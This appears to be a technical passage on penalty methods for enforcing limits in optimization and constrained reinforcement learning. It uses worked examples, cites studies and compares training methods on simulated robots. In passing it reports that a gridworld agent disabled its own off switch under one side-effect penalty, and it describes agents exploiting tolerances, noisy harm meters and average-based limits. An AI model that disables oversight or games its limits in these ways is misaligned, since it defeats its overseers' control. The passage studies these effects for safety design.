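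Large weights make the search slow, however. Suppose the agent has a second activity y, with a reward of 5y − y² and no limit. At w = 999, the score curves a thousand times more sharply in x beyond the limit than in y. A gradient method must take steps small enough to be stable in x, and each step then closes at most 0.2 percent of the remaining distance in y. Nocedal and Wright therefore recommend raising the weight in stages and starting each search from the previous answer. They suggest multiplying the weight by ten if the last search took little computation, and by only 1.5 if it took a lot.

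### The augmented Lagrangian method

In 1969, Hestenes and Powell proposed a way to remove the leftover violation without an ever larger weight. As Bertsekas (1976) explains, the method adds the penalty to the Lagrangian instead of to the original objective. Near the limit, the agent in the worked example maximizes

12x − x² − λ(x − 4) − w(x − 4)²,

where λ is the current estimate of the multiplier. (Once x is more than λ/(2w) below the limit, the two added terms stop changing, so further unused room earns no extra credit.) The best choice exceeds the limit by

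v = (4 − λ)/(2(1 + w)),

which is zero if λ = 4. The designer doesn't need to know this value in advance. The method starts at λ = 0 and adds 2wv to λ after each round. With w fixed at 9, this gives:

| Round | λ | Violation | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.02 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 3.96 | 0.002 | 3.996 |
| 4 | 3.996 | 0.0002 | 3.9996 |

A squared penalty alone would need a weight of 9,999 to get the violation down to 0.0002.

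At λ = 4 the function is smooth and its optimum is exactly at the limit. This doesn't contradict the proof about smooth penalties, because the added terms have a slope of 4 at the limit instead of being flat. That slope offsets the marginal reward. The added terms are zero at the limit and give the agent a small credit just inside it.

The augmented Lagrangian puts the optimum exactly at the limit only if λ is correct. If the reward doubles to 24x − 2x² and λ stays at 4, the agent exceeds the limit by 0.18. If λ is 6 under the original reward, the agent stops short of the limit, at x = 3.9. A hinge with a weight of 10 gives x = 4 under both rewards. Any sufficiently high weight works for the hinge, but the augmented Lagrangian depends on its updates to find an accurate multiplier.

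The method can also work where an ordinary Lagrangian has a duality gap. Rockafellar (1974), in *Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Functions and Duality in Nonconvex Programming*, proved that it closes the gap if the reward does not outgrow every multiple of the squared violation and the best attainable reward V(u) does not jump as soon as the limit loosens. For a finite weight to suffice, V must also stay below some smooth curve that touches it at u = 0. The agent with three plans meets all these conditions. With λ = 0, the aggressive plan incurs a penalty of 16w, so any weight above 1.875 makes the modest plan the best. A squared penalty is exact by itself here because the shadow price is zero and the agent has no small violations to choose from.

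### Limits with an infinite shadow price

A hinge penalty can also fail at every finite weight. Consider maximizing x subject to x² ≤ 0. The only permitted choice is x = 0, but the penalized score, x − wx², is highest at

x = 1/(2w).

This is 0.05 at w = 10 and 0.0005 at w = 1,000, so the agent breaks the limit at every weight.

If the limit loosens by u, x can rise to √u, so the best reward is V(u) = √u. Loosening the limit by 0.0001 raises the reward by 100 per unit of loosening, and loosening it by only 0.000001 raises the reward by 1,000 per unit. This rate grows without bound as u approaches 0, so the shadow price is infinite and the problem is not calm. The problem also violates Slater's condition.

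A finite weight fails here because the designer measures harm as x². A hinge penalty on x² is a squared penalty on x, so its slope is zero at the limit. If the designer writes the limit as |x| ≤ 0 instead, x = 0 is still the only permitted choice, but any weight above 1 enforces it. A finite weight also works if the designer allows a little harm. With the limit x² ≤ c, the threshold weight is 1/(2√c), which is 5 for c = 0.01 and 50 for c = 0.0001.

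Constraint qualifications exclude such cases. Roughly, they rule out limits that an agent can overstep by a substantial distance while the measured violation stays close to zero. MIT's *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions* gives a two-dimensional example in which the aim is to maximize x. The permitted region lies between the line y = 0 and a curve that flattens into that line at x = 1, narrowing to a sharp tip. At the tip, straight-line approximations to the constraints require y to be zero but do not prevent x from exceeding 1, and no multipliers exist. If the curve is y = (1 − x)³, for example, loosening that constraint by 0.001 lets x rise from 1 to 1.1.

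### Distant gains

Suppose the worked example also includes an option with a violation of 10 and a reward of 232. The marginal reward at the limit is still 4, but the new option's reward is 200 higher than that of compliance, or 20 per unit of violation, so the threshold weight is 20. At a weight of 5, small violations score less than compliance, since x = 5 scores 35 − 5 = 30 and compliance scores 32, but the new option scores 232 − 50 = 182.

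As with the agent that had three plans, tests near the limit would not reveal the problem. An optimizer that searched in small steps from x = 4 would stay there, and a weight of 5 would seem safe. A better optimizer that could reach the distant option would break the limit by 10 under the same penalty.

This cannot happen in a convex problem, where each unit of loosening raises V by no more than the previous one. Here the first unit raises V by only 3, and most of the gain of 200 comes in a jump at the end.

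The jump also creates a duality gap. The dual function's minimum is about 66.3, at a multiplier of about 16.6, while the best reward under the limit is 32. If the linear penalty is below about 16.6 per unit of harm, the agent takes the distant option, and if it is higher, the agent does nothing.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which the reward has no jump. Restated as a maximization problem, the example has an agent choose x between 0 and π/2, which gives a reward of 1 − cos x and does harm of sin x. If a fixed weight times the harm is subtracted from the reward, the agent does the maximum harm when the weight is below 1 and none when it is above 1, so no weight selects a point in between. They use the example to criticize fixed weighted sums, but they exempt penalties that apply only to violations.

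The hinge works in Ramirez and colleagues' example, but the weight must exceed a threshold that is higher than the multiplier. If the limit on harm is 0.6, the best permitted reward is 0.2 and the multiplier is 0.75. The maximum harm earns a reward of 1, which is 0.8 more, and exceeds the limit by 0.4, so the threshold is 0.8/0.4 = 2. At a weight of 1.5, the agent loses by slightly exceeding the limit but gains by causing the maximum harm. Ramirez and colleagues also tried a damped method of updating the multiplier, which is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. It converged to the constrained optimum at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

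Squared penalties deter large violations better than small ones. In the example with the distant option, a squared penalty with a weight of 2 equals 200 for a violation of 10, which is enough to deter it, but the agent still exceeds the limit by 0.67. A penalty of 5v + 2v² prevents both violations. Its corner at v = 0 prevents the small one, and its value of 250 at v = 10 deters the large one.

If the reward grows with the square of the violation, a hinge penalty may fail at every finite weight. In an example restated from Nocedal and Wright, the reward is 5x² and x must equal 1. A hinge penalty grows only linearly, so 5x² eventually exceeds it whatever the weight, and x can grow without bound. A squared penalty with a weight above 5 prevents this.

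### Fixed fines and capped penalties

Suppose the agent pays a fixed fine for breaking the limit, whatever the size of the violation. Once it owes the fine, going further over the limit doesn't increase the fine, so it goes to x = 6. With a fine of 3, it ends up with 36 − 3 = 33, compared with 32 for complying, so it does as much harm as it would with no penalty.

A fine above 4 enforces the limit in the worked example because it exceeds the total gain from the most profitable violation, which is 36 − 32 = 4. With the distant option available, the fine would have to exceed 200. Economists who study law enforcement say that a fixed fine lacks marginal deterrence, because it gives an offender no reason to choose a smaller offense over a larger one.

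A cap has the same effect on a hinge penalty. Suppose the weight is 6 but the total penalty cannot exceed 3. The penalty reaches the cap at a violation of 0.5 and stays at 3 for any larger violation. The agent goes to x = 6 and again ends up with 33, even though the weight is above the original threshold of 4. A higher weight only makes the penalty reach the cap at a smaller violation, so the best choice is still x = 6 even at a weight of six million.

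A finite weight can still enforce the limit if the cap is on the measure of harm rather than on the penalty. Suppose that the measured violation stops rising at 0.5, as happens with some measures of side effects in simulated agents. At a weight of 6, the agent still goes to x = 6, because it gains 4 and incurs a penalty of only 3. The maximum penalty is 0.5w, so any weight above 8 makes the penalty exceed the gain and enforces the limit. A designer who sees large violations under a heavy weight therefore needs to find out whether the penalty or the measure of harm has stopped rising.

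### Limits that no option satisfies

No weight can enforce an impossible limit. Suppose that another source adds 5 units of harm to the meter reading in the worked example, while the limit stays at 4. The violation is now x + 1, which is positive even if the agent does nothing, so the hinge becomes a linear penalty on every unit of activity. At a weight of 6 the agent stops at x = 3, and at 12 or more it stops completely. An unnecessarily large weight did no damage when the agent could meet the limit, but here it eliminates all the reward and the violation remains.

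If two limits conflict, their weights determine which one is violated. Suppose the factory may produce at most 4 units but has an order for at least 5. One hinge penalty applies to production above 4, and another to production below 5.

| Weight on excess | Weight on shortfall | Optimal x | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
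| 100 | 70 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Between 4 and 5, one more unit of activity adds to the excess and reduces the shortfall by the same amount, so only the cap's weight minus the order's weight matters. If this difference is above 4, the factory keeps to the cap. If it is below 2, the factory fills the order, and in between it breaks both limits. Multiplying both weights in the table by ten makes the factory keep to the cap instead of breaking both limits, although the ratio of the weights is the same. Power grid operators choose the weights in their dispatch software partly to set such priorities.

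Dai and Zhang (2021), in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization*, studied the method on convex problems in which no option satisfies every constraint. They proved that, under certain conditions, the multipliers grow without bound while the violations approach the smallest attainable level, measured by the root of the sum of their squares. In the factory example, x approaches 4.5, which divides the violation equally between the two limits. With w = 9, both multipliers eventually rise by about 9 per round. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that keeps growing is a useful warning that a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. A single fixed weight gives no such warning, and a violation could equally mean that the weight is too low.

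However, a search can keep violating a limit even when the limit is possible to meet. Nocedal and Wright show that a search can settle at an infeasible stationary point, where the agent breaks the limit and no small change reduces the violation to first order. For example, if the limit on measured harm is 4, harm might dip to 5 in one region and fall below 4 only in a distant one. A search that starts near the dip can get stuck there, and raising the weight makes it harder to leave because every route out first increases the violation.

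## What an optimizer does with a tolerance

Designers often leave small violations unpenalized, because the meter is noisy or because a slight excess does little damage. In the worked example, a tolerance of 0.5 means that the hinge penalty starts at 4.5 instead of 4, so the agent maximizes

12x − x² − w·max(0, x − 4.5).

The marginal reward at 4.5 is 3, so at any weight of 3 or more the agent chooses x = 4.5, and its reward rises from 32 to 33.75. The designer may have meant the tolerance for occasional slips, but the agent exceeds the limit by 0.5 every time. Raising the weight further doesn't change this, because the penalty at 4.5 is zero at every weight.

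A hinge with a tolerance of t is an ordinary hinge whose limit is looser by t. Above the threshold weight for that looser limit, the agent picks the best option with a violation of at most t, which earns V(t). An option with a smaller violation s earns at most V(s), so if V(s) is less than V(t) for every s below t, the agent uses the whole tolerance.

The optimizer gains V(t) − V(0), which is 4t − t² in the worked example for tolerances up to 2. For a small tolerance, this is roughly the shadow price times the tolerance. At t = 0.5, that estimate is 2 and the true gain is 1.75.

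At weights below the threshold, a tolerance may reduce the penalty for a violation without changing what the agent chooses. With w = 2, the agent chooses x = 5 with or without a tolerance of 0.5, but the tolerance cuts its penalty from 2 to 1.

### When part of the tolerance goes unused

A tolerance has no effect on a constraint that isn't binding. If the limit is 7, the agent stops at x = 6 with or without a tolerance. If the limit is 4 and the tolerance is 3, the agent also stops at x = 6 and leaves one unit of the tolerance unused.

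Gaps between the options also affect how much of a tolerance an optimizer uses. The agent with three plans gains nothing from a tolerance below 4, since its aggressive plan exceeds the limit by 4. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) chose among treatment strategies for simulated sepsis patients, with a budget for total treatment and a tolerated probability of exceeding it. When the tolerated probability was 20 percent, the selected strategies used on average only 48 percent of that allowance, and when it was 50 percent, they used 79 percent. With only 21 strategies to choose from, probably few fell close to the tolerated level.

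An optimizer that stops anywhere within 0.1 of the best score can miss 4.5 on either side. Near 4.5, moving down lowers the score by about 3 per unit, so the optimizer may stop up to 0.033 short. Moving up lowers the score by about w − 3 per unit, so the optimizer may overshoot by up to 0.033 at a weight of 6 but only 0.001 at a weight of 100. Raising the weight therefore reduces the possible overshoot but doesn't change the possible shortfall.

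Barrier penalties also keep the agent off the boundary. A barrier starts inside the limit and grows without bound as the agent approaches it. The usual choice is a logarithm, with which the agent maximizes

12x − x² + μ·ln(4 − x),

where μ sets the strength of the barrier. At μ = 1 the agent stops at x = 3.78 and earns 31.05. At μ = 0.1 it stops at 3.98 and earns 31.90. Moving the barrier out to 4.5 at μ = 1 shifts the optimum to 4.22, so the agent takes up most of the extra room but never reaches the edge.

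The lost reward is a drawback in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) avoid it by moving the barrier at each update. They place a hinge penalty partway between the agent's current cost and the limit, and they prove that the penalty in the underlying update is exact once its weight is at least the multiplier. If the worked example started at x = 0 and each update allowed half the remaining distance to the limit of 4, the interim limits would be 2, 3, 3.5 and so on. The first needs a weight of at least 8, twice the threshold at the true limit.

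### Safety margins

A designer can also use the agent's tendency to go to the boundary. If the stated limit is 3.5 and the weight is at least 5, the agent stops at x = 3.5 and earns 29.75. This margin of 0.5 lowers the reward by 2.25, and a margin of m lowers it by 4m + m². A designer who needs a tolerance of 0.5 for a noisy meter can combine it with the margin by stating the limit as 3.5, and the agent then goes to 4.

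However, a margin does not make up for too small a weight. At w = 3 the agent goes to 4.5 whether the stated limit is 4, 3.5 or 3, because the marginal penalty is the same beyond any of these limits. A margin does help with a squared penalty. At w = 9 the agent exceeds a stated limit of 4 by 0.2, but if the designer states the limit as 3.78, the agent exceeds that limit and stops almost exactly at 4.

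Control engineers call these margins back-offs, or constraint tightening. *A Constraint-Tightening Approach to Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) traces the idea to work by van Hessem and Bosgra in 2002 on linear systems with random disturbances. Chemical plants especially need back-offs because they tend to earn most at their limits. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines an active constraint as one the operator should hold at its limiting value for the best economic result. But a plant running exactly at a limit will exceed it whenever a disturbance pushes the wrong way.

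Suppose the harm in the worked example is x plus a normally distributed disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. With no margin, the harm exceeds 4 half the time. To comply with a given probability, the designer sets the margin to the standard deviation times the standard normal quantile for that probability. *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024) uses a version of this formula for linear systems.

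| Required probability of compliance | Margin | Optimal x | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 3.67 | 30.58 |
| 99% | 0.47 | 3.53 | 29.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.62 | 3.38 | 29.15 |

Better control that halves the standard deviation also halves the margin, which at 95 percent recovers about 0.74 of the lost reward. Skogestad recommends setting a plant's production rate at its bottleneck because tight control there keeps the back-off small.

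The table assumes that the designer states a limit for x itself. If the hinge penalty instead applies to the harm that occurs, the disturbance smooths the kink in the expected penalty, and the size of the weight matters again. A small increase in activity raises the expected penalty by w times the probability of a violation per unit of activity, so at the optimum that probability equals the marginal reward divided by w. The agent goes to about 4.24 at a weight of 4, to exactly 4 at a weight of 8, and to about 3.66 at a weight of 100, where the harm still exceeds the limit nearly 5 percent of the time. A large weight therefore creates a safety margin, but the designer can't calculate its size without knowing the marginal reward and the size of the disturbances.

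When no formula fits, engineers find the margin by simulation. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020), Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated bioreactor in which microbes make a blue pigment. They first trained it without margins and simulated it 500 times. For each limit and time step, they took the gap between the average value and a high quantile as a provisional margin. They then scaled all the margins by a common factor, retraining and simulating the controller with different factors until they were 99 percent confident that at least 99 percent of runs would stay within every limit throughout. The margins lowered the final pigment concentration by about 8 percent, from 0.172 to 0.159, but the controller without them broke both limits.

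According to *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025), N samples cannot support a confident guarantee of a violation rate below 1/N without much stronger assumptions about the distribution. For example, 500 simulation runs are too few to guarantee a rate of one violation in a thousand without such assumptions.

### Limits on an average

Many constraints apply only to an average. The usual formulation of constrained reinforcement learning, which Milosevic and colleagues follow, limits the expected cost of the agent's behavior, so the agent can choose where to incur the cost that the limit allows.

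Suppose two situations are equally common, the agent gains 4 per unit of violation in the first and 1 in the second, and the average violation may be at most 0.5. Over one situation of each kind, the agent can then exceed the limits by a total of 1 unit. It gains 2.5 if it exceeds both limits by 0.5, and 4 if it exceeds only the first, by 1. It therefore uses the whole allowance in the first situation, where the violation is twice the permitted average. If the first situation came up only once in a hundred times, the same average would permit a violation of 50 in it.

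A limit on average harm is even looser than one on average violation, because unused room in one situation offsets violations in another. Suppose the agent alternates between the activity in the worked example and the second activity from the section on theorems, which has a reward of 5y − y² and a limit of 2. With no allowance, total harm over the two can be at most 6. The agent chooses x = 4.75 and y = 1.25, which gains 2.44 on the first activity and loses 1.31 on the second compared with staying at both limits. It meets the average limit exactly but exceeds the first activity's limit every time.

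Kim and Jang evaluated 21 strategies against a budget of 12 treatments per patient. Twelve of the strategies stayed within the budget on average, but 5 of those 12 exceeded it more than a fifth of the time. A rule that limited only the estimated average selected strategies that exceeded the budget 42.7 percent of the time. Limiting the probability of an overrun to 20 percent reduced this to 12.6 percent, but survival was 26.6 percentage points lower than under the best strategy that stayed within the budget on average. Raising the tolerated probability to 50 percent reduced that loss to 2.5 points.

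A tolerated probability of violation restricts how often the agent exceeds the limit, but not by how much. If the worked example allowed violations a fifth of the time, the agent would go all the way to x = 6 on those occasions. Kim and Jang also tested a stricter rule, which accounts for the size of overruns by requiring the average of the worst fifth of outcomes to stay within the budget.

### Errors in the measured harm

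Even a meter that is right on average can mislead an optimizer near the limit. Suppose the agent has three plans, the limit is 4, and each plan's reading is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. Under a hinge penalty of weight 10, the agent chooses the most rewarding plan whose reading is 4 or less.

| True harm | Reward | Possible readings | Probability that the agent chooses it |
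|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 33.75 | 4 or 5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 32 | 3.5 or 4.5 | 1/4 |
| 3.5 | 29.75 | 3 or 4 | 1/4 |

The chosen plan has an average reading of 3.75 and an average true harm of 4.125. The agent chooses the plan with a harm of 4.5 only when the meter reads too low, so the errors no longer cancel out. The measured violation is always zero, but the true violation is 0.5 half the time.

More search makes this worse. If the agent had ten different plans with a true harm of 4.5, the probability that at least one was estimated at 4 would be 99.9 percent. Kim and Jang found the same tendency when they added random errors to their cost estimates. The rule that limited the estimated average chose a strategy whose true average was over the budget 4.6 percent of the time with 7 candidates and 8.0 percent with 21. They call this an instance of the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks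 best tends to turn out worse than estimated.

A margin helps only if it covers the errors in the options that the optimizer picks. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, tested this on two simulated chemical plants and a water network, using a learned model in place of the true constraint. They used conformal prediction, a standard method, to set a margin that covered the model's error for about 90 percent of random inputs. The optimizer's decisions broke the true constraint in 37 to 51 percent of cases without the margin and in 35 to 49 percent with it.

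In a further test on the two plants, the margin covered as few as 17 percent of the optimizer's decisions. In almost every run, the margin covered random points equally close to the boundary 12 to 70 percentage points more often, so closeness to the boundary did not explain the low coverage. When Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimizer away from the boundary, coverage rose to 100 percent in 28 of 30 runs.

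With one type of model, setting the margin to cover 99 percent of random inputs protected the optimizer's decisions but made their objective values 20 to 26 percent worse. With a neural network, the margin was not enough to protect them.

Thind and colleagues' own method checks the margin on the decisions the optimizer returns. They run the optimizer on 300 new objectives, test each decision against the true constraint, and accept the margin only if at most 19 fail. This limit is strict enough to support a target failure rate of 12 percent even though they test 40 margins. They rechecked 22 of the accepted margins on fresh objectives, and none failed more than 5 percent of the time. The eight rejected margins they rechecked failed 13 to 20 percent of the time.

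If meter errors vary from one reading to the next, a second reading of the chosen plan is enough to reveal the bias. In the example with three plans, a plan chosen at a reading of 4 would average 4.3 when measured again. An error built into a model repeats with every reading, so the designer needs some access to the true harm. Thind and colleagues needed 1,800 simulator runs to choose and certify one margin, and the certificate covers only the optimizer they tested. A different optimizer, or the same one with more starting points, may return different decisions, so the designer would have to certify the margin again.

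## Experiments with simulated agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts this policy, usually over millions of steps in a simulator. A designer can count harm as a separate cost, such as one unit per collision, and limit the expected cost per episode. The theorems describe the best policies, but training produces a policy through many small updates based on noisy data, so a trained agent may behave differently.

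### The vase and the omelette

An agent can also do damage that nobody thought to list in advance. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent this with a general penalty. At every step, they subtract a measure of disruption, multiplied by the penalty weight β, from the reward. In one of their examples, an agent has to get somewhere quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. The designer wants the agent to walk around the vase. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, and the designer wants it to break the eggs because the task requires it.

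Each example has its own threshold weight. Suppose walking through the vase saves the agent 2 units of reward, the omelette earns 50, and breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as one unit of disruption. The agent spares the vase if the penalty weight β is above 2 and makes the omelette if β is below 50, so any weight between 2 and 50 produces both results. If the recipe takes three eggs and each counts as a unit, the upper threshold falls to 50/3, or about 17.

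A suitable weight exists only because breaking the vase gains less reward per unit of disruption than breaking the eggs. If going around the vase reduced the reward by 60 units, any weight that saved the vase would also stop the agent from making the omelette. The penalty distinguishes disruptions by how much reward they bring, which is only a rough guide to whether the designer would approve of them.

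In this problem, the weight can be too high as well as too low. A weight above both thresholds acts as a ban on disruption. Krakovna and colleagues reject such bans because they would rule out making an omelette, however much reward it earned.

### Measures of disruption

The choice of measure matters as much as the penalty's weight. Krakovna and colleagues compare the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the starting state. Their simplest measure, unreachability, is 0 if the agent can easily restore the baseline and 1 if it cannot restore it at all. Breaking one vase therefore gets the same score of 1 as breaking a hundred.

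Their own measure, relative reachability, takes account of every state that the agent could bring about. If R(a, s) is the ease of getting from state a to state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain and immediate, the measure is the average over all states s of

max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s)).

Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so a hundred broken vases score higher than one.

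The experiments tested the measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, and the agent can push it back later. But after pushing it back, the agent stands on the other side of the box, so neither route allows an exact return to the starting state, and unreachability is 1 for both.

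For each measure, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. On a scale where 1 means the agent took the safe route and 0 means the box ended up in the corner, unreachability scored 0 even at its best weight, while relative reachability scored close to 1. Unreachability is already at its maximum on both routes, so a larger weight gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe one, though a large weight can make up for some other measures that stop rising.

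A higher weight cannot correct a badly chosen baseline either. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. When the baseline was the starting state, eating the sushi counted as an irreversible disruption, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt. This took no extra steps, so the agent lost no reward by interfering.

A different problem appears when the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone.

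The experiments also tested attainable utility, a measure proposed by Turner and colleagues that averages the change in how well the agent could achieve each of a set of other goals. It did as well as relative reachability in the box world. Both measures can count losses alone or gains as well, and the choice mattered in a gridworld where the agent could disable its own off switch. With doing nothing as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered any change. However, penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

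These results show that a suitable weight exists for some measures and not for others. They are less informative about how to find it, because the experimenters picked each weight using a performance score that reflected the designer's true preferences, and a designer with a new task has no such score.

### Dual updates

If the designer can state a cost limit, the most common approach is to learn the multiplier during training. The agent pays λ per unit of cost, and after each round a dual update changes λ:

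new λ = max(0, λ + η·(cost − limit)),

where η sets the size of the change. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline in experiments, combines this rule with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method that restricts how far the policy can move in one update.

The multiplier depends on past violations, and the policy then takes time to adjust to the multiplier. Suppose the agent in the worked example starts at x = 6 with λ = 0. In each round it moves halfway to 6 − λ/2, the best choice for the current λ, while λ changes by x − 4.

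| Round | Activity x | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 3.16 | 5.69 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.05 |
| 12 | 4.36 | 3.29 |

The multiplier reaches its correct value, 4, in round 2, but the agent is still well over the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. By the time activity has fallen to 4, the multiplier is 6.25, and activity continues down to 3.16. The multiplier then falls too far, and the agent exceeds the limit again. In this example the swings gradually die out. A much smaller η would prevent them, but the agent would take longer to comply.

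Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the same pattern in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. The agent behaves unsafely while the multiplier is small and too cautiously once it has grown. They also found that starting PPO-Lagrangian with a high multiplier often made the agent too cautious, while starting with a low one could lead to long violations.

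### Hinge penalties in training

A hinge penalty with a fixed weight applies in full as soon as the agent exceeds the limit, so there is no multiplier to wait for. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method, P3O, on this idea. At each update it looks for the policy that maximizes

estimated gain in reward − κ·max(0, predicted cost − limit),

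where κ is the penalty weight. If there are several limits, each has its own hinge.

Their main theorem states that the penalized and constrained updates have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. This is slightly too strong, because violations can tie with compliance when the weight exactly equals the multiplier, as in the problem of maximizing x subject to x ≤ 0. The proof relies on a chain of inequalities that is contradictory only if at least one of them is strict. It also assumes that the constrained optimum is the best option under the Lagrangian. That holds for convex problems, but Zhang and colleagues describe their problem as nonconvex, so the true threshold may be higher than the multiplier.

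The Lagrange multiplier is not known in practice. The experiments use a penalty weight of κ = 20 for every task, after rescaling the estimated effects of actions on reward and on cost so that both have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about one. Without the rescaling, a task with larger rewards would need a larger weight.

In one test of P3O, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a narrow strip through the middle. With a cost limit of 50, P3O earned a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 190 at a cost of 28, leaving almost half of the allowed cost unused. In a second test, the agent collects apples and must avoid bombs, with a cost limit of 0.5. P3O earned 4.57 at a cost of 0.51, slightly over the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 3.49 at a cost of 0.48.

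Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, argue that a hinge is too weak against large violations. Their method, EPO, subtracts

(1/μ)·(αv + (1 − α)v²),

where v is the violation and 1/μ is the penalty weight. They set α to 1 for small violations, which gives a plain hinge, to 0.5 for medium ones and to 0 for large ones, which gives a squared penalty. They prove that the optimum approaches the constrained one as the weight grows without bound. They also prove that with α = 1 a finite weight is enough if it is strictly greater than the largest multiplier, which avoids the problem of ties.

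However, they train with a smooth penalty instead of a hinge, because a hinge has no well-defined slope at the limit. They replace v with ln(1 + eᵛ), where v is now negative inside the limit. This curve is already positive and rising before the agent reaches the limit, and its slope at the limit is half the hinge's slope beyond it. The smoothing removes the corner that made excess weight harmless, so increasing the weight now makes the agent stop earlier. With this change alone, the agent in the worked example stops at exactly 4 if the weight is 8, at about 3.1 if it is 20, and at about 1.65 if it is 100.

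C3PO is Milosevic and colleagues' moving hinge penalty, described in the section on tolerances. Their theorem, like P3O's, allows the weight to equal the multiplier, but the proof in their appendix requires the weight to be strictly larger.

### Whether trained agents end at the limit

Milosevic and colleagues compared eight methods on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots. In the locomotion tasks, robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost for going too fast. In the navigation tasks, they earn reward for reaching targets and incur a cost for entering hazardous areas. The cost limit was 25 in every task. C3PO used a weight of 30 and allowed each update to use 5 percent of the remaining room. The table gives the average reward after training, with the average cost in parentheses.

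| Task | C3PO | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,122 (21.2) | 3,210 (28.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 (13.3) | 3,020 (27.0) | 3,033 (23.2) |
| Humanoid | 5,389 (1.2) | 5,492 (4.2) | 5,814 (12.7) |
| Hopper | 1,674 (9.9) | 1,633 (14.6) | 240 (38.8) |
| CarButton | 2.3 (53.4) | 0.2 (40.9) | 0.3 (39.2) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 5.7 (17.1) | 9.4 (22.5) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5.0) | 0.9 (13.1) | 30.9 (31.7) |
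| PointPush | 4.5 (20.2) | 0.7 (14.1) | 0.6 (18.2) |

In theory, an agent with a large enough hinge weight should end exactly at a binding limit, but few of these agents did. C3PO and P3O each exceeded the limit on two tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. On the other tasks, the two hinge methods often stayed well below the limit. The Humanoid robot trained with C3PO had a cost of only 1.2, while the one trained with PPO-Lagrangian reached about 8 percent more reward at a cost of 12.7, still within the limit.

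The noise discussed below is a more likely explanation for the unused room than C3PO's small steps toward the limit. An agent that used its full 5 percent of the remaining room at every update would have taken up 95 percent of the original room after about 60 updates.

On CarButton, C3PO ended at a cost of 53.4 with a weight of 30. The limit could be met, since another dual-update method ended at a cost of 23.8, although with a reward of −1.2. C3PO may have missed the limit because the weight was below the threshold or because training had settled on a poor policy, and a run at a single weight is not enough to tell which.

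In a larger comparison, Belouadah and colleagues tested twelve methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with the same cost limit of 25. EPO stayed within the limit on eight tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on five, but EPO's reward was lower on seven of the nine. EPO's final costs were between 11 and 19 in the five locomotion tasks, which is consistent with a smoothed penalty that starts to act before the limit, but they were 24 to 25 in the navigation tasks.

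Their own method, CSPO, keeps the dual update and adds a squared penalty on the current violation. While the agent is over the limit, it pays

λ + αv/s²

per unit of cost, where v is the violation, s is the slope of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The second term applies at once and disappears when the agent returns to the limit, so it does not change the constrained optimum. Dividing by s² makes the correction stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy, and gentler where it responds sharply and the agent might overshoot. In the worked example, s is 1. With the same dual update as in the table of rounds and α = 0.85, the multiplier peaks at 4.91 instead of 6.25, and activity falls no lower than 3.66 instead of 3.16.

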